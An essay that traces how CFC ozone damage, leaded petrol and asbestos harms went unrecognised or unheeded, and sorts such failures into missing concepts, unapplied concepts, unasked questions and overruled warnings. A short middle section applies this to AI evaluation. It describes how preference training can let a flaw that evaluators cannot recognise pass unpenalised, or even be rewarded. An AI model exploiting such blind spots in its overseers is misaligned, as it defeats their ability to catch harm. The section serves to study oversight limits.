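# Harms that went unrecognised because no concept of the hazard existed, and what they imply for judging superhuman AI

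## What does it mean for a hazard to have no concept?

A hazard is a way something can do harm, and the harm is the damage it actually does. Companies, governments and scientists review products to catch hazards early, yet some products have passed every check of their day and then done great damage. A common explanation is that the reviewers could have done no better, because nobody at the time knew that such a harm could exist. The usual example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators and spray cans.

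In 1973 the British chemist James Lovelock reported in *Nature* that he had found CFC-11, one of the two main commercial CFCs, in every air sample he tested over the Atlantic on a voyage between Britain and Antarctica. He used a detector he had invented, which could pick out a few molecules of a gas among a trillion molecules of air. The American chemist Sherwood Rowland recalled in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995) that the amount in the atmosphere roughly equalled the total that industry had ever made, so hardly any of it had broken down. Lovelock wrote that the presence of these compounds "constitutes no conceivable hazard". According to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, a school text on ozone, the gases seemed unchangeable and therefore harmless.

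Lovelock valued CFCs as tracers and was not looking for danger. His own summary of his career, *Significant scientific contributions by James Lovelock*, includes a study that used them to identify air from cities, and at sea he wanted to learn how air passes between the hemispheres. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, writes that "nobody imagined any threat from these inert compounds". A year after Lovelock's paper, Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina predicted that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

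Lovelock later explained that by "no conceivable hazard" he had meant "no conceivable toxic hazard". The narrower claim holds up fairly well, since CFCs are not poisonous at the trace levels he was measuring, and every chemist knew how to ask whether a gas was poisonous. But Schummer argues that no chemist of the time would have imagined that a compound could have an "ozone depletion potential" as it has a boiling point. Reference tables now list this property, with CFC-11 set at 1 and halon 1301, a firefighting gas, at 10. In 1973 chemists did not know there was such a property to measure, so they could not have noticed that the value for CFC-11 was missing. A hazard has no concept, in the sense used here, when people lack the question as well as the answer.

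### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Scholars of regulation have names for different degrees of not knowing. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examines fourteen hazards, from X-rays to asbestos, and how long governments took to act on each. It argues against using "uncertainty" for three different conditions.

Risk means that people know what can go wrong and know the odds. The European Environment Agency's example is asbestos since 1965, when doctors already knew that the dust caused lung disease and cancer. Uncertainty means that people know what can go wrong but cannot put odds on it. The Agency's example is feeding antibiotics to farm animals, which scientists have suspected since 1969 of making human infections harder to treat. Ignorance means that people do not know what can go wrong, so they have nothing to put odds on. The Agency's examples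 are CFC damage to the ozone layer before 1974 and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, before researchers linked it to asbestos in 1959. Decision theorists use the word "unawareness" for much the same condition, in which a person has not thought of a possibility at all, rather than thinking it improbable.

Asbestos comes up under both risk and ignorance because the labels apply to a particular harm at a particular date. The Agency dates the first credible warning about asbestos dust to 1898, so for sixty years people could know that asbestos was dangerous without knowing about one of the worst harms it caused. The question of whether "the danger of asbestos" was known therefore combines two or three questions with different answers.

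The Agency recommends a different response to each condition. For a risk, it recommends removing the known cause. Under uncertainty, it recommends reducing exposure before harm is proven. Ignorance is harder to address because there is no known cause to remove, so the Agency suggests indirect measures: long-term monitoring, using many sources of information, relying less on any single technology, and watching for general warning signs such as a chemical's persistence in the environment. Lovelock found that CFCs persist but took this as reassuring. A regulator following the Agency's advice would treat the same finding as a warning sign, even without knowing about chlorine chemistry.

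Two of the editors, Brian Wynne and Andy Stirling, study how governments use science. Wynne's *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992) had already called for rethinking science and policy on prevention. Stirling's *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012) sorts the conditions into a four-box grid by how confident people are about the odds and about the possible outcomes. The grid adds ambiguity, in which people disagree about what should count as harm. In Stirling's example of genetically modified crops, one side may be thinking of human health and the other of who owns the seed. Ambiguity can remain after the event, because two people can see the same outcome and still disagree about whether it did damage.

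Stirling cautions that the boxes describe how people regard their knowledge, and that two competent people can put the same case in different boxes. A regulator who believes she faces a calculable risk may be in a state of ignorance, and her calculation will not reveal it. Stirling names ozone depletion, mad cow disease and related diseases, and hormone-disrupting chemicals as three cases in which the first warnings came from outside formal risk assessment.

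### Four ways to miss a harm

"Ignorance" is still too broad a term for judging a reviewer, because it does not specify who is ignorant. Faber, Manstetten and Proops (1992), in *Humankind and the Environment*, also begin with risk, uncertainty and ignorance, then divide ignorance into kinds. Judging reviewers requires separate names for four situations. The everyday example of a missing concept has to come from the past, since anyone who can describe the harm today already has the concept.

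| Name | What it means | Everyday example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | Nobody anywhere had yet described the kind of harm or the mechanism behind it. | In the first weeks of X-ray photography a patient holds a hand in the beam, and nobody alive has heard of a radiation burn. | A search across all relevant fields turns up no description from before the review, and the discovery needed a new observation or theory. |
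| Unapplied concept | The relevant knowledge existed in some field, but nobody had connected it to the product. | One flatmate knows that lilies poison cats, the other knows that a neighbour's cat comes in at night, and they never compare notes. | Publications from before the review contain each half of the argument, and no document joins the halves. |
| Unasked question | The reviewer knew of this kind of harm but did not think to check for it. | A buyer who knows that cellars flood views a house in August and never asks about the cellar. | The reviewer's own manuals, or reviews of similar products, include the check, and the file on this product does not. |
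| Overruled warning | Someone named the harm at the time and was not heeded. | A passenger says that a tyre looks flat, and the driver, who is late, sets off. | A dated letter, article or minute names the harm, and a reply or decision shows that people with the power to act had received it. |

Missing concepts are the hardest to establish, because the evidence is the lack of any earlier description of the harm. A historian can search for years without finding one, and then a single forgotten paper in another language overturns the finding. The preface to the Agency's study, for example, gives 1974 as the date of the first warning on CFCs, but adds in the same sentence that "important clues" may have gone unnoticed before then.

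The concept of a hazard was missing if its discoverers needed an instrument or theory that did not exist at the time of the review, and merely unapplied if someone could have found the hazard then with a few months in a library. Molina and Rowland finished their first work on CFCs in about four months, and Schummer reports that all the data they required were already in print. By 1973, then, the ozone hazard looks more like an unapplied concept than a missing one. That may not have been true in the 1930s, when production began, so any verdict has to take the date of the review into account.

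Schummer points out that a hazard can look so obvious after its discovery that people wonder why nobody had seen it, and that this can distort later moral judgements. Two published facts are quick to connect once someone has pointed to them. Before that, they sit among hundreds of thousands of others, and no one has a reason to pick out that pair. If both facts were in the literature, the connection was possible. Whether a competent reviewer should have made it depends on how far apart the two fields were and on whether anything, such as an odd measurement, was drawing attention to the gap.

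It is also a mistake to count too much as a warning. Almost any new product attracts critics, and some will turn out to have been right to worry, but for reasons unrelated to the eventual damage. Someone who objected to CFCs because they were synthetic had not warned anyone about ozone. A warning has to name the kind of harm that occurred, or something close to it. Where such warnings existed, better knowledge might not have changed much. The Agency found that misplaced certainty about safety had delayed action in most of the cases it reviewed, and it judged a lack of political will to be a bigger factor than any shortage of trusted information.

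The four can also overlap in one product. A company may dismiss a sound warning about one harm while a second, still unnamed harm builds up in the same customers. Long latency, the delay between exposure and visible harm, makes such combinations likely. The Agency observes that for both CFCs and asbestos the delay was so long that decades of further damage were already on the way before anyone could have acted to stop it.

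### The claim under test

According to the explanation at the start, no reviewer could have flagged CFCs, leaded petrol, asbestos or thalidomide before the science existed. Leaded petrol contains an added lead compound that stops engines from knocking but spreads a poison through the air. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that builders used for insulation and fireproofing, and its dust scars the lungs and causes cancer. Thalidomide is a sedative of the 1950s that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy.

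Defenders of the reviewers can use the claim that no concept of the hazard existed as an excuse. Critics prefer to blame careless makers. Schummer notes that people have often accused chemists of hubris, and he lists thalidomide among the cases. Neither explanation has to fit all four products.

The claim is true only if, when reviewers first passed each product, nobody had a concept of its hazard. If the concept existed but nobody applied it, the claim is weaker, because a better-read reviewer could have raised the alarm. If nobody asked the relevant question, or if a warning was overruled, the claim is false. The claim also assumes that a reviewer cannot flag a product without knowing what harm to expect. The Agency's advice on persistence suggests otherwise, at least for a reviewer who is willing to say "this will be everywhere for a century and we do not know what it does there". It is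 fair to object that such alarms might often be false, and the Agency itself accepts that too much precaution deprives society of useful inventions.

### Why the question arises for AI

Reviewers now judge AI systems as well as chemicals. For AI, an evaluator is the person, team or AI system that judges whether an output is good and safe. Evaluators help shape a system through training on human approval, then test it for a list of dangers before release. In this kind of training, people usually compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict what people will prefer, then adjust the main system until the second model scores its outputs highly.

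An evaluator can penalise only the faults she recognises. Suppose she marks two equally useful answers out of ten, and one has a kind of flaw she has never heard of. Both get eight, so training does not discourage the flaw. If the flaw also makes the answer more convenient, that answer gets nine, and training encourages the flaw. Something like this happened with CFCs. The chemists who developed them as refrigerants wanted a gas that would not burn, poison anyone or react with anything, and that same inertness let the molecules survive long enough to reach the stratosphere.

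The concern grows with superhuman output, meaning AI work that the best human experts could not have produced and may be unable to check fully. Examples would be a proof that no specialist can follow, or a new material designed on principles that no laboratory uses. Researchers have responded with scalable oversight, a group of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Many of these methods use AI assistance, for instance by having one system look for mistakes in another's work.

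In most failures of evaluation, the evaluator will know what a mistake looks like but overlook one in a long piece of work. Help with checking directly addresses this problem, but CFCs posed a different one. A molecule of CFC-11 has only five atoms, and chemists knew its structure completely. Schummer thinks this simplicity helped mislead them by giving an illusion of perfect knowledge. Checking the molecule more carefully would not have revealed the hazard. An evaluator could likewise follow and agree with every step of an AI system's work, yet pass something harmful because they lacked the concept needed to recognise the harm.

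## Could anyone have foreseen that CFCs would destroy ozone?

### What the reviewers of 1930 tested

Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people or catch fire when they leaked. General Motors, which made refrigerators as well as cars, asked its chemist Thomas Midgley to find a safer gas. In a passage reprinted by Today in Science History, the company's research director, Charles Kettering, later said the gas had to be non-flammable, non-toxic, non-irritating and cheap.

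Midgley chose to work with fluorine, although people warned him that it was hazardous. Kettering, in his memoir *Thomas Midgley, Jr*, recalls that the team made three or four small batches of dichlorodifluoromethane, or CFC-12, and let animals breathe them. The first batch did no harm, even when the gas replaced all the nitrogen in the animals' air. The other batches killed the animals quickly because they contained an impurity, and Kettering thought Midgley had almost missed the discovery. When Midgley presented the work to fellow chemists, he inhaled one of the new gases and breathed it out over a lit candle, which went out.

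Outside laboratories also tested the gas, including the US Bureau of Mines, which studied its effects on animals at Midgley's suggestion. Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930), in *RI 3013 Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, noted that the public would be breathing an organic fluorine compound for the first time. They gave most attention to poisoning and explosion, because the new refrigerant was meant to reduce those two dangers. The company chose CFC-12 based on their results and those of one other laboratory, while the Bureau was still working out the lethal dose.

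Underwriters' Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, then tested the available refrigerants on groups of twelve guinea pigs. Sulphur dioxide at 1% of the air or less killed or seriously injured the animals within five minutes. CFC-12 at 20% of the air for two hours did not injure them, which put it in the safest class. Later experiments also found low toxicity. The National Academies' *Fluorocarbon 12* gives a lethal concentration for rats of 62% of the air over three hours.

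The testers therefore correctly assessed the danger to a householder, a repairman or a firefighter who breathes a lot of the gas for a short time. None of these tests examined what happened to the gas after it left the room. In *Chlorine*, the British photochemist George Porter (1996) concluded that the industrial chemists and their managers "did all reasonable testing that was expected of them".

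That seems fair for 1930, when the gas was supposed to stay inside a machine. It is less convincing for later decades, because CFCs came to be used in sprays, first for insect repellent during the Second World War and then in cans for the home. By 1976 cosmetic and household sprays accounted for about 58% of CFC sales, according to Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*. A spray can is designed to release all its gas, so anyone reviewing that use had a reason to ask where the gas went, even without knowing anything about ozone.

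Commercial production of CFC-12 began in 1931 and of CFC-11 in 1932, James Calm writes in a history of refrigerants. Yearly releases of the two were still insignificant in the 1950s but passed 700,000 tonnes in the early 1970s, according to the 1995 United Nations brochure *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*.

### Which pieces of the argument existed

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. In 1930, the year of the Bureau's report, the British scientist Sidney Chapman explained why the upper atmosphere contains a layer of it. His theory has four reactions:

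- O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O
- O + O₂ → O₃
- O₃ + ultraviolet light → O₂ + O
- O + O₃ → 2 O₂

Sunlight splits ordinary oxygen molecules, and the freed atoms join other oxygen molecules to make ozone. Sunlight also splits ozone, but this causes little net loss because the freed atom usually makes a new ozone molecule. Ozone is permanently removed when a free oxygen atom reacts with an ozone molecule to make two ordinary oxygen molecules. The amount of ozone settles where production equals loss, so anything that speeds up the loss will thin the layer.

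Chemists also knew that chlorine and light could set off very long chain reactions. Porter explains that in a mixture of chlorine and hydrogen, one unit of light can make as many as a million chlorine molecules react, because each step leaves a loose atom that starts the next. In 1949 his laboratory in Cambridge began to observe such short-lived fragments directly. It found chlorine monoxide (ClO), which later proved central to ozone loss. Porter recalls that chemists kept studying it through the 1960s without seeing any relevance to the ozone layer, because nobody knew of a source of chlorine there.

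In 1970 the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen published work on how nitrogen oxides affect ozone. These gases catalyse its destruction without being used up, so a trace of them can destroy a great deal of ozone. One source of them is nitrous oxide, which lasts long enough in the air to reach the stratosphere, where it breaks up. The argument against CFCs is very nearly the same, with chlorine in place of nitrogen. In 1971 the American chemist Harold Johnston warned that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic aircraft could thin the ozone layer. Molina's *Polar Ozone Depletion (Nobel Lecture)* cites both men's papers.

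| Piece of the argument | Who had it | When |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs are stable and do not burn | Refrigerant chemists | 1930 |
| A balance of reactions maintains the ozone layer | Chapman | 1930 |
| One chlorine atom can drive a long chain of reactions | Photochemists | By 1930 |
| Chlorine monoxide exists, and how it reacts | Porter's laboratory | From 1949 |
| Traces of a catalyst can thin the ozone layer | Crutzen, Johnston | 1970–71 |
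| CFCs are accumulating in the air | Lovelock | Measured 1971, published 1973 |
| Chlorine destroys ozone in a repeating cycle in the stratosphere | Stolarski and Cicerone; Molina and Rowland | 1973 |

A reviewer in 1930 could not have worked out that CFCs would destroy ozone, because nobody had yet described how a trace gas could control the amount of ozone, and nobody could detect CFCs in open air. By 1973 the concept existed, but nobody had applied it to CFCs.

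The 1950s and 1960s are harder to judge. A curious chemist could have worked out that CFCs would last long enough to reach the stratosphere and release chlorine there, but would have had little reason to think such small amounts mattered until Crutzen's work. So 1970 seems the most defensible date for when the harm became foreseeable.

Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, two American scientists, came closest to making the connection before Molina and Rowland. In 1973 they worked out the cycle by which chlorine destroys ozone, then looked for things that might put chlorine into the stratosphere. They considered volcanoes and exhaust from the planned space shuttle's rockets. They did not think of the main source, CFCs, which Lovelock had measured without seeing any danger in them.

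### How Molina and Rowland made the connection

Rowland started with the question of what eventually happens to CFC-11. In 1973 he asked the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had funded his work on radioactive tracers since 1956, to let him study it. The Commission agreed, provided that he took the money from his existing work. Molina, who had just joined the group, chose the problem from several on offer. Rowland admits that neither had significant experience with atmospheric chemistry.

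They first checked how the lower atmosphere normally removes gases. Visible sunlight breaks down coloured gases, but CFCs are transparent to it. Rain washes out gases that dissolve in water, but CFCs barely dissolve. The atmosphere's natural oxidants react with almost all compounds that have carbon–hydrogen bonds, but CFC-11 and CFC-12 contain no hydrogen.

That left ultraviolet light. CFC-11 absorbs wavelengths below about 220 nanometres, but oxygen and ozone higher up block everything below 290 before it reaches the ground. A molecule must drift roughly 25 or 30 kilometres up before light it can absorb reaches it. At the very top of the atmosphere it would last a few weeks at most, but only a tiny share of the gas is high enough at any time, so the average molecule survives for decades. Molina and Rowland estimated lifetimes of 40 to 150 years for CFC-11 and CFC-12. The best estimates in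 1995 were 50 and 102 years respectively.

When ultraviolet light does split the molecule, a chlorine atom comes loose. At 30 kilometres it is about a thousand times more likely to hit ozone and react than to react with methane, the main alternative. Two reactions then follow:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The two reactions add up to O₃ + O → 2 O₂, which is Chapman's loss reaction. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can repeat the cycle. It removes about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound and drifts back down. Industry was releasing roughly a million tons of CFCs a year.

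Rowland (1987) later wrote that the work "suddenly took an ominous turn" when he and Molina found this chain. Stolarski and Cicerone had not yet published their version, so the two groups found the same cycle independently, within a year of each other.

The paper appeared in *Nature* in June 1974 but got little attention until the American Chemical Society held a press conference in September. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air samples, and the amount of CFC-11 at each height closely matched the prediction. Later measurements also found chlorine monoxide there.

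### Why the gas builds up so slowly

A short calculation shows why nobody could have waited for visible damage. Let E be the amount of gas that people release each year, T its average lifetime in years, and B the amount in the air. Each year the air gains E and loses a fraction 1/T of what it holds, so B changes at a rate of E − B/T. If emissions start from nothing and then stay constant, the amount after t years is:

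B = E × T × (1 − exp(−t/T))

The term in brackets rises from zero towards one, so the burden levels off at E × T, when the air loses as much gas as it gains. With a lifetime of 100 years, 20 years of constant emission brings the burden to 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%, of its final level, even though nearly all the gas emitted in those years is still in the air.

Using the lifetimes of 52 and 102 years in Willi and colleagues, the share of the final burden works out as follows.

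| Years of constant emission | CFC-11 | CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 18% |
| 50 | 62% | 39% |
| 100 | 85% | 62% |

The formula also explains the 1974 forecast. Molina and Rowland calculated that the air held about five years' worth of CFC production at the rates of the time. With a lifetime of 40 to 150 years, the formula gives a final amount of 40 to 150 years' worth, or 8 to 30 times as much, which is close to the 10 to 30 times they predicted. US production was growing by almost 9% a year, so the actual total was on course to exceed that forecast.

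Someone who looked for thinning ozone twenty years into the CFC era would have been looking at the effect of only a small fraction of the gas, so finding no thinning would have been poor evidence that CFCs were safe. A chemist can estimate how long a chemical will persist without knowing of any harm it causes, which is why regulators can screen chemicals for persistence.

The forecast of slow damage also shaped the political response. Rowland and Molina called for a ban on CFCs in cosmetic and household sprays, and Canada, the United States and a few Nordic countries adopted one. Most governments did not, and other uses grew. The American Institute of Physics's magazine reported in 1995 that world production stayed at about a million tons a year from 1974 to 1990. Willi and colleagues consider the delay understandable because many scientists still doubted the theory, and those who accepted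 it expected noticeable losses only around the middle of the twenty-first century. Even so, by the late 1970s people could no longer say that nobody had described the hazard.

### The hole that the theory did not predict

Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. A hundred units would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure, and the world average is about 300. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that before 1985, models predicted a loss of about 1% per decade worldwide. Scientists expected to see the loss first at a height of about 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose.

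In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ozone measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica. October readings there had been between 300 and 320 Dobson units in the 1960s but had dropped below 200 by 1984. Ozone had disappeared much faster than predicted, and at a different place and height.

The 1974 calculation had covered only reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland had acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaves on particles in the stratosphere, but nobody had guessed what it does there.

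In winter, a ring of strong winds isolates the air over Antarctica, which grows cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Most of the chlorine there is normally bound in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone. In 1986, the American chemist Susan Solomon and her colleagues, including Rowland, proposed that these compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles and release their chlorine. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine into atoms, which begin to destroy ozone.

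Low in the polar stratosphere there are few loose oxygen atoms, so the 1974 cycle cannot run quickly. Another route takes over, in which two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine:

- ClO + ClO → ClOOCl
- ClOOCl + sunlight → Cl + ClOO
- ClOO → Cl + O₂

Both chlorine atoms are then free to attack more ozone. Porter had worked out this pairing in his laboratory by 1953. He thought it unimportant at the time because the chlorine and oxygen in his experiments ended up as they had begun. Part of the explanation for the ozone hole had been in print for about thirty years.

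For a while, some scientists could still attribute the loss to ozone-poor air rising from below, and others to the solar cycle. In 1987 NASA flew instruments into the region and found that chlorine monoxide rose sharply where ozone fell, with the two curves mirroring each other in detail. That spring, 95% of the ozone between 14 and 23 kilometres disappeared in less than two months.

### What happened to the satellite readings

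NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been mapping ozone since 1978, so people wondered why NASA had not found the hole first. Richard McPeters, who led the ozone data team, said its software never deleted any data, contrary to the popular story that it discarded the low readings as errors. He was replying to the German statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who had heard the story as a cautionary tale about his own field and wrote to NASA to check it, as he describes in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters traced the story to a colleague who had not been working on the data and gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

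The software estimated ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles, which ran from 200 to 650 units. It was unreliable far outside that range, so it flagged any value below 180 as possibly wrong. The team was working many months behind and reached the October 1983 data in mid-1984. Bhartia and McPeters, who were both on the team, say it noticed a sudden jump in flags within hours.

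They suspected a fault in the ageing satellite, ruled it out, and then checked its readings against data from the South Pole, the only Antarctic ground station whose data they had. The South Pole figure was about 300 units, nearly twice the satellite's, because the operators there had used the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew this yet. New South Pole data in October 1984 matched the satellite's, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. The British paper came out before the conference.

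This account comes mostly from people with a reputation to defend, and Farman remembered events differently. In a British Library interview, which a reader quotes beneath Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he claimed that the software had flagged about 70% of that October's data and nobody was looking. But he agreed that NASA had kept the readings and had known about the losses before his paper appeared. The conference summary from December 1984 also supports the team's account, because it predates the British paper by five months.

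Schmidt, a climate scientist, blames poor communication between separate groups rather than too much faith in software. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA asking whether satellites could confirm his low readings. His letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone passed it to the satellite team. The Halley Bay data were not in the international archive that the team used. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had also measured very low ozone in 1982 at Syowa, another Antarctic station. He presented his results at a conference in 1984, but they attracted little notice.

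The British group had hesitated too. In *Interview of Joseph Farman* (Norton, 1999), Farman said he had dismissed slight downward trends in the 1970s as noise because his two Antarctic stations disagreed. When the large losses appeared, his group needed time to decide whether they were real. The instruments in all three programmes could detect the damage without anyone understanding its cause. Deciding which surprising numbers to believe slowed people down, and the theory they had gave them no reason to expect these losses.

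### How long the damage lasts

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs and similar gases. They had started planning controls before the ozone hole was discovered, and Bhartia and McPeters think the discovery mainly helped persuade the public and politicians to accept them. Willi and colleagues report that the treaty has ended almost 99% of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances. Studies suggest that without it, the ozone layer would have been severely depleted worldwide by the middle of this century.

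Scientists usually count the ozone layer as recovered when the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere returns to its 1980 level. It had not yet done so when Willi and colleagues wrote in 2021. Once emissions stop, the amount of each gas in the air falls by the same fraction every year, and the lifetimes above imply that half the CFC-11 remains after 36 years and half the CFC-12 after 71.

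## Was the harm of leaded petrol and asbestos unknown?

Before Thomas Midgley worked on refrigerants, he worked on engine knock for General Motors. Petrol engines of the time tended to knock, meaning that some of the fuel exploded at the wrong moment and wasted power. In 1921 Midgley and his colleagues found that adding a little tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid, stopped the knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. When it burned, the lead left the exhaust as fine dust.

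Existing knowledge was enough to raise concern about leaded petrol. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and Rosner and Markowitz point out in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985) that specialists in workplace disease had long since identified it as a danger in factories. Asbestos is a more mixed case, because people noticed one of its harms within twenty years of the start of large-scale mining but two others only decades later.

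### The warnings about lead in petrol

In October 1922, four months before leaded petrol first went on sale, the chemistry professor William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service about the lead additive. He called it "a serious menace to the public health" and reported that early production had already badly poisoned several people. He also predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The official who received the letter wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on industry for data.

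The Surgeon General, who led the Service, then asked the chemical company DuPont whether it had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that the companies had thought about it seriously but had no experimental data. He still expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

Clark's letter is an overruled warning, because it names a harm and Midgley's reply shows that the makers knew of the concern. Clark warned of lead poisoning as doctors then understood it, an illness with stomach pains, weakness and, in bad cases, convulsions. It was not yet known whether the exhaust gave ordinary people that illness or affected them in some other way.

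General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to investigate leaded petrol. By 1924 the contract required the Bureau to get approval from the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, before publishing anything. R. R. Sayers, whose team later tested CFC-12, reported that the Bureau had found no lead poisoning in its experimental animals.

Before those results came out, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's experimental plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died between 26 and 30 October 1924, and another 35 had tremors, palsies or hallucinations. The *New York Times* found more than 300 poisonings in two years at a DuPont plant, which the men called "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of them had snatched at insects that were not there. In 1925 a labour campaigner put the deaths at 11. Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts at least 17 deaths across the refineries.

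These men had handled the concentrated additive, and Midgley blamed them for letting it soak through the skin of their hands and arms. Drivers and pedestrians were exposed to far smaller amounts of lead, as dust. The deaths proved that the additive was dangerous to make but did not show what the exhaust did to the public. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol anyway.

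### The conference of 1925

The Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington on 20 May 1925. A month earlier, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and the industry's strongest critic, had told a meeting of safety engineers that lead poisoning would come on so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) quotes his claim at the conference that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would miss the condition in someone who had inhaled the lead. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead, granted that a company might control its own factory but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

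Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Robert Kehoe, a doctor General Motors had hired the year before, promised that the companies would stop selling it as soon as anyone showed "an actual hazard", but said they would not give up such a valuable product because of opinions.

Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains that under this promise, selling leaded petrol was right if it was harmless, but if it was harmful, the public would carry the risk for the long time it took to prove it. The critics wanted the makers to have to prove safety first.

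They had almost no evidence about the public, and most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from the Bureau's work. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in the statistics of the large cities would justify a ban. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who also consulted for Ethyl, argued that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal poisonings.

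That argument works only for a harm that doctors can see within 27 months. An earlier speaker, the medical director of Reconstruction Hospital in New York, had treated 39 patients after the Bayway disaster. Some had no symptoms and seemed healthy on examination, but their stools contained lead. He suggested that a considerable number of people might be poisoned in this way without coming to a doctor's attention.

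### The study of 252 men

The Ethyl Corporation stopped selling leaded petrol in May 1925 and a committee of seven experts took seven months to investigate. They examined 252 men:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol, for up to two years | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers with leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers with unleaded petrol | 21 |
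| Workers in two factories with heavy exposure to lead dust | 61 |

The committee found "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. It went back on sale in June 1926. The committee had not said that it was safe, though newspapers widely reported that the experts had cleared it. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (U.S. Public Health Service, 1926) warned that the slight storage of lead the committee had observed might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". The committee asked Congress to pay for continued research as the number of cars grew.

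Congress never funded further studies, and on Kehoe's advice the Public Health Service left them to the industry. By his own account, his industry-built laboratory became the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. The committee's study could not have revealed much about slow or mild injury, because it covered only adult men with a short history of exposure. It included no children, whose developing brains later turned out to be the most vulnerable.

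### Kehoe's threshold

Kehoe built a theory of lead in the body that lasted for about forty years. He held that some lead in the body is normal because lead is a natural part of the environment, that the body reaches a balance in which it gets rid of as much lead as it takes in, and that lead does no harm below a certain level in the blood. He set that level at 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood for infants and young children, and estimated a safe level in air of 100 micrograms per cubic metre.

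Kehoe fed volunteers lead or exposed them to it and measured what they excreted, so the claim about balance rested on real data. But a steady level of lead in the body can still be harmful because, as with CFCs in the air, the level depends on how much goes in. A person who takes in twice as much lead still reaches balance, but at twice the level.

Kehoe defined lead poisoning by its clinical symptoms and set his threshold at the lowest level of lead at which those symptoms appeared. Under this definition, a child with 60 micrograms and no symptoms was not poisoned. His laboratory could not have revealed an injury without symptoms, because he would have recorded the injured person as healthy, with a normal amount of lead. Even if all his measurements were accurate, his conclusion that lead was harmless below the threshold could still be wrong.

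### What Patterson and Needleman added

According to Mielke, nobody before the 1940s could measure lead in small enough quantities to understand what leaded petrol did. The mass spectrometer, which physicists developed to separate forms of uranium for the atomic bomb, made this possible. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, combined it with very clean laboratories so that stray lead would not contaminate his samples.

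In 1965 Clair Patterson challenged the assumption that normal lead levels were natural. He used the chemistry of the Earth to estimate how much lead people would take in if nobody had ever mined it. A comparison published by Caltech has a person absorbing 1 microgram a day from food in an uncontaminated world and 20 in the modern one. He estimated that the air before industry held 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, while the air in the cities of his day held more than 1, about 2,000 times as much. Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

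If Patterson was right, the "unexposed" Americans in every earlier comparison also had a lot of lead in their bodies, though somewhat less than the "exposed" ones. He also argued that classical lead poisoning was one end of a continuous range of reactions, and that lead below the accepted threshold could have effects that doctors would find difficult or impossible to detect, or would attribute to another cause. He wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

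He had no patients, however, and a lead level 100 times higher than natural does not by itself prove harm. The evidence of harm came in 1979 from Herbert Needleman, a doctor who studied children in two towns near Boston. A blood test mostly reflects lead from recent weeks, so he collected baby teeth, which store lead for years. None of the children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning.

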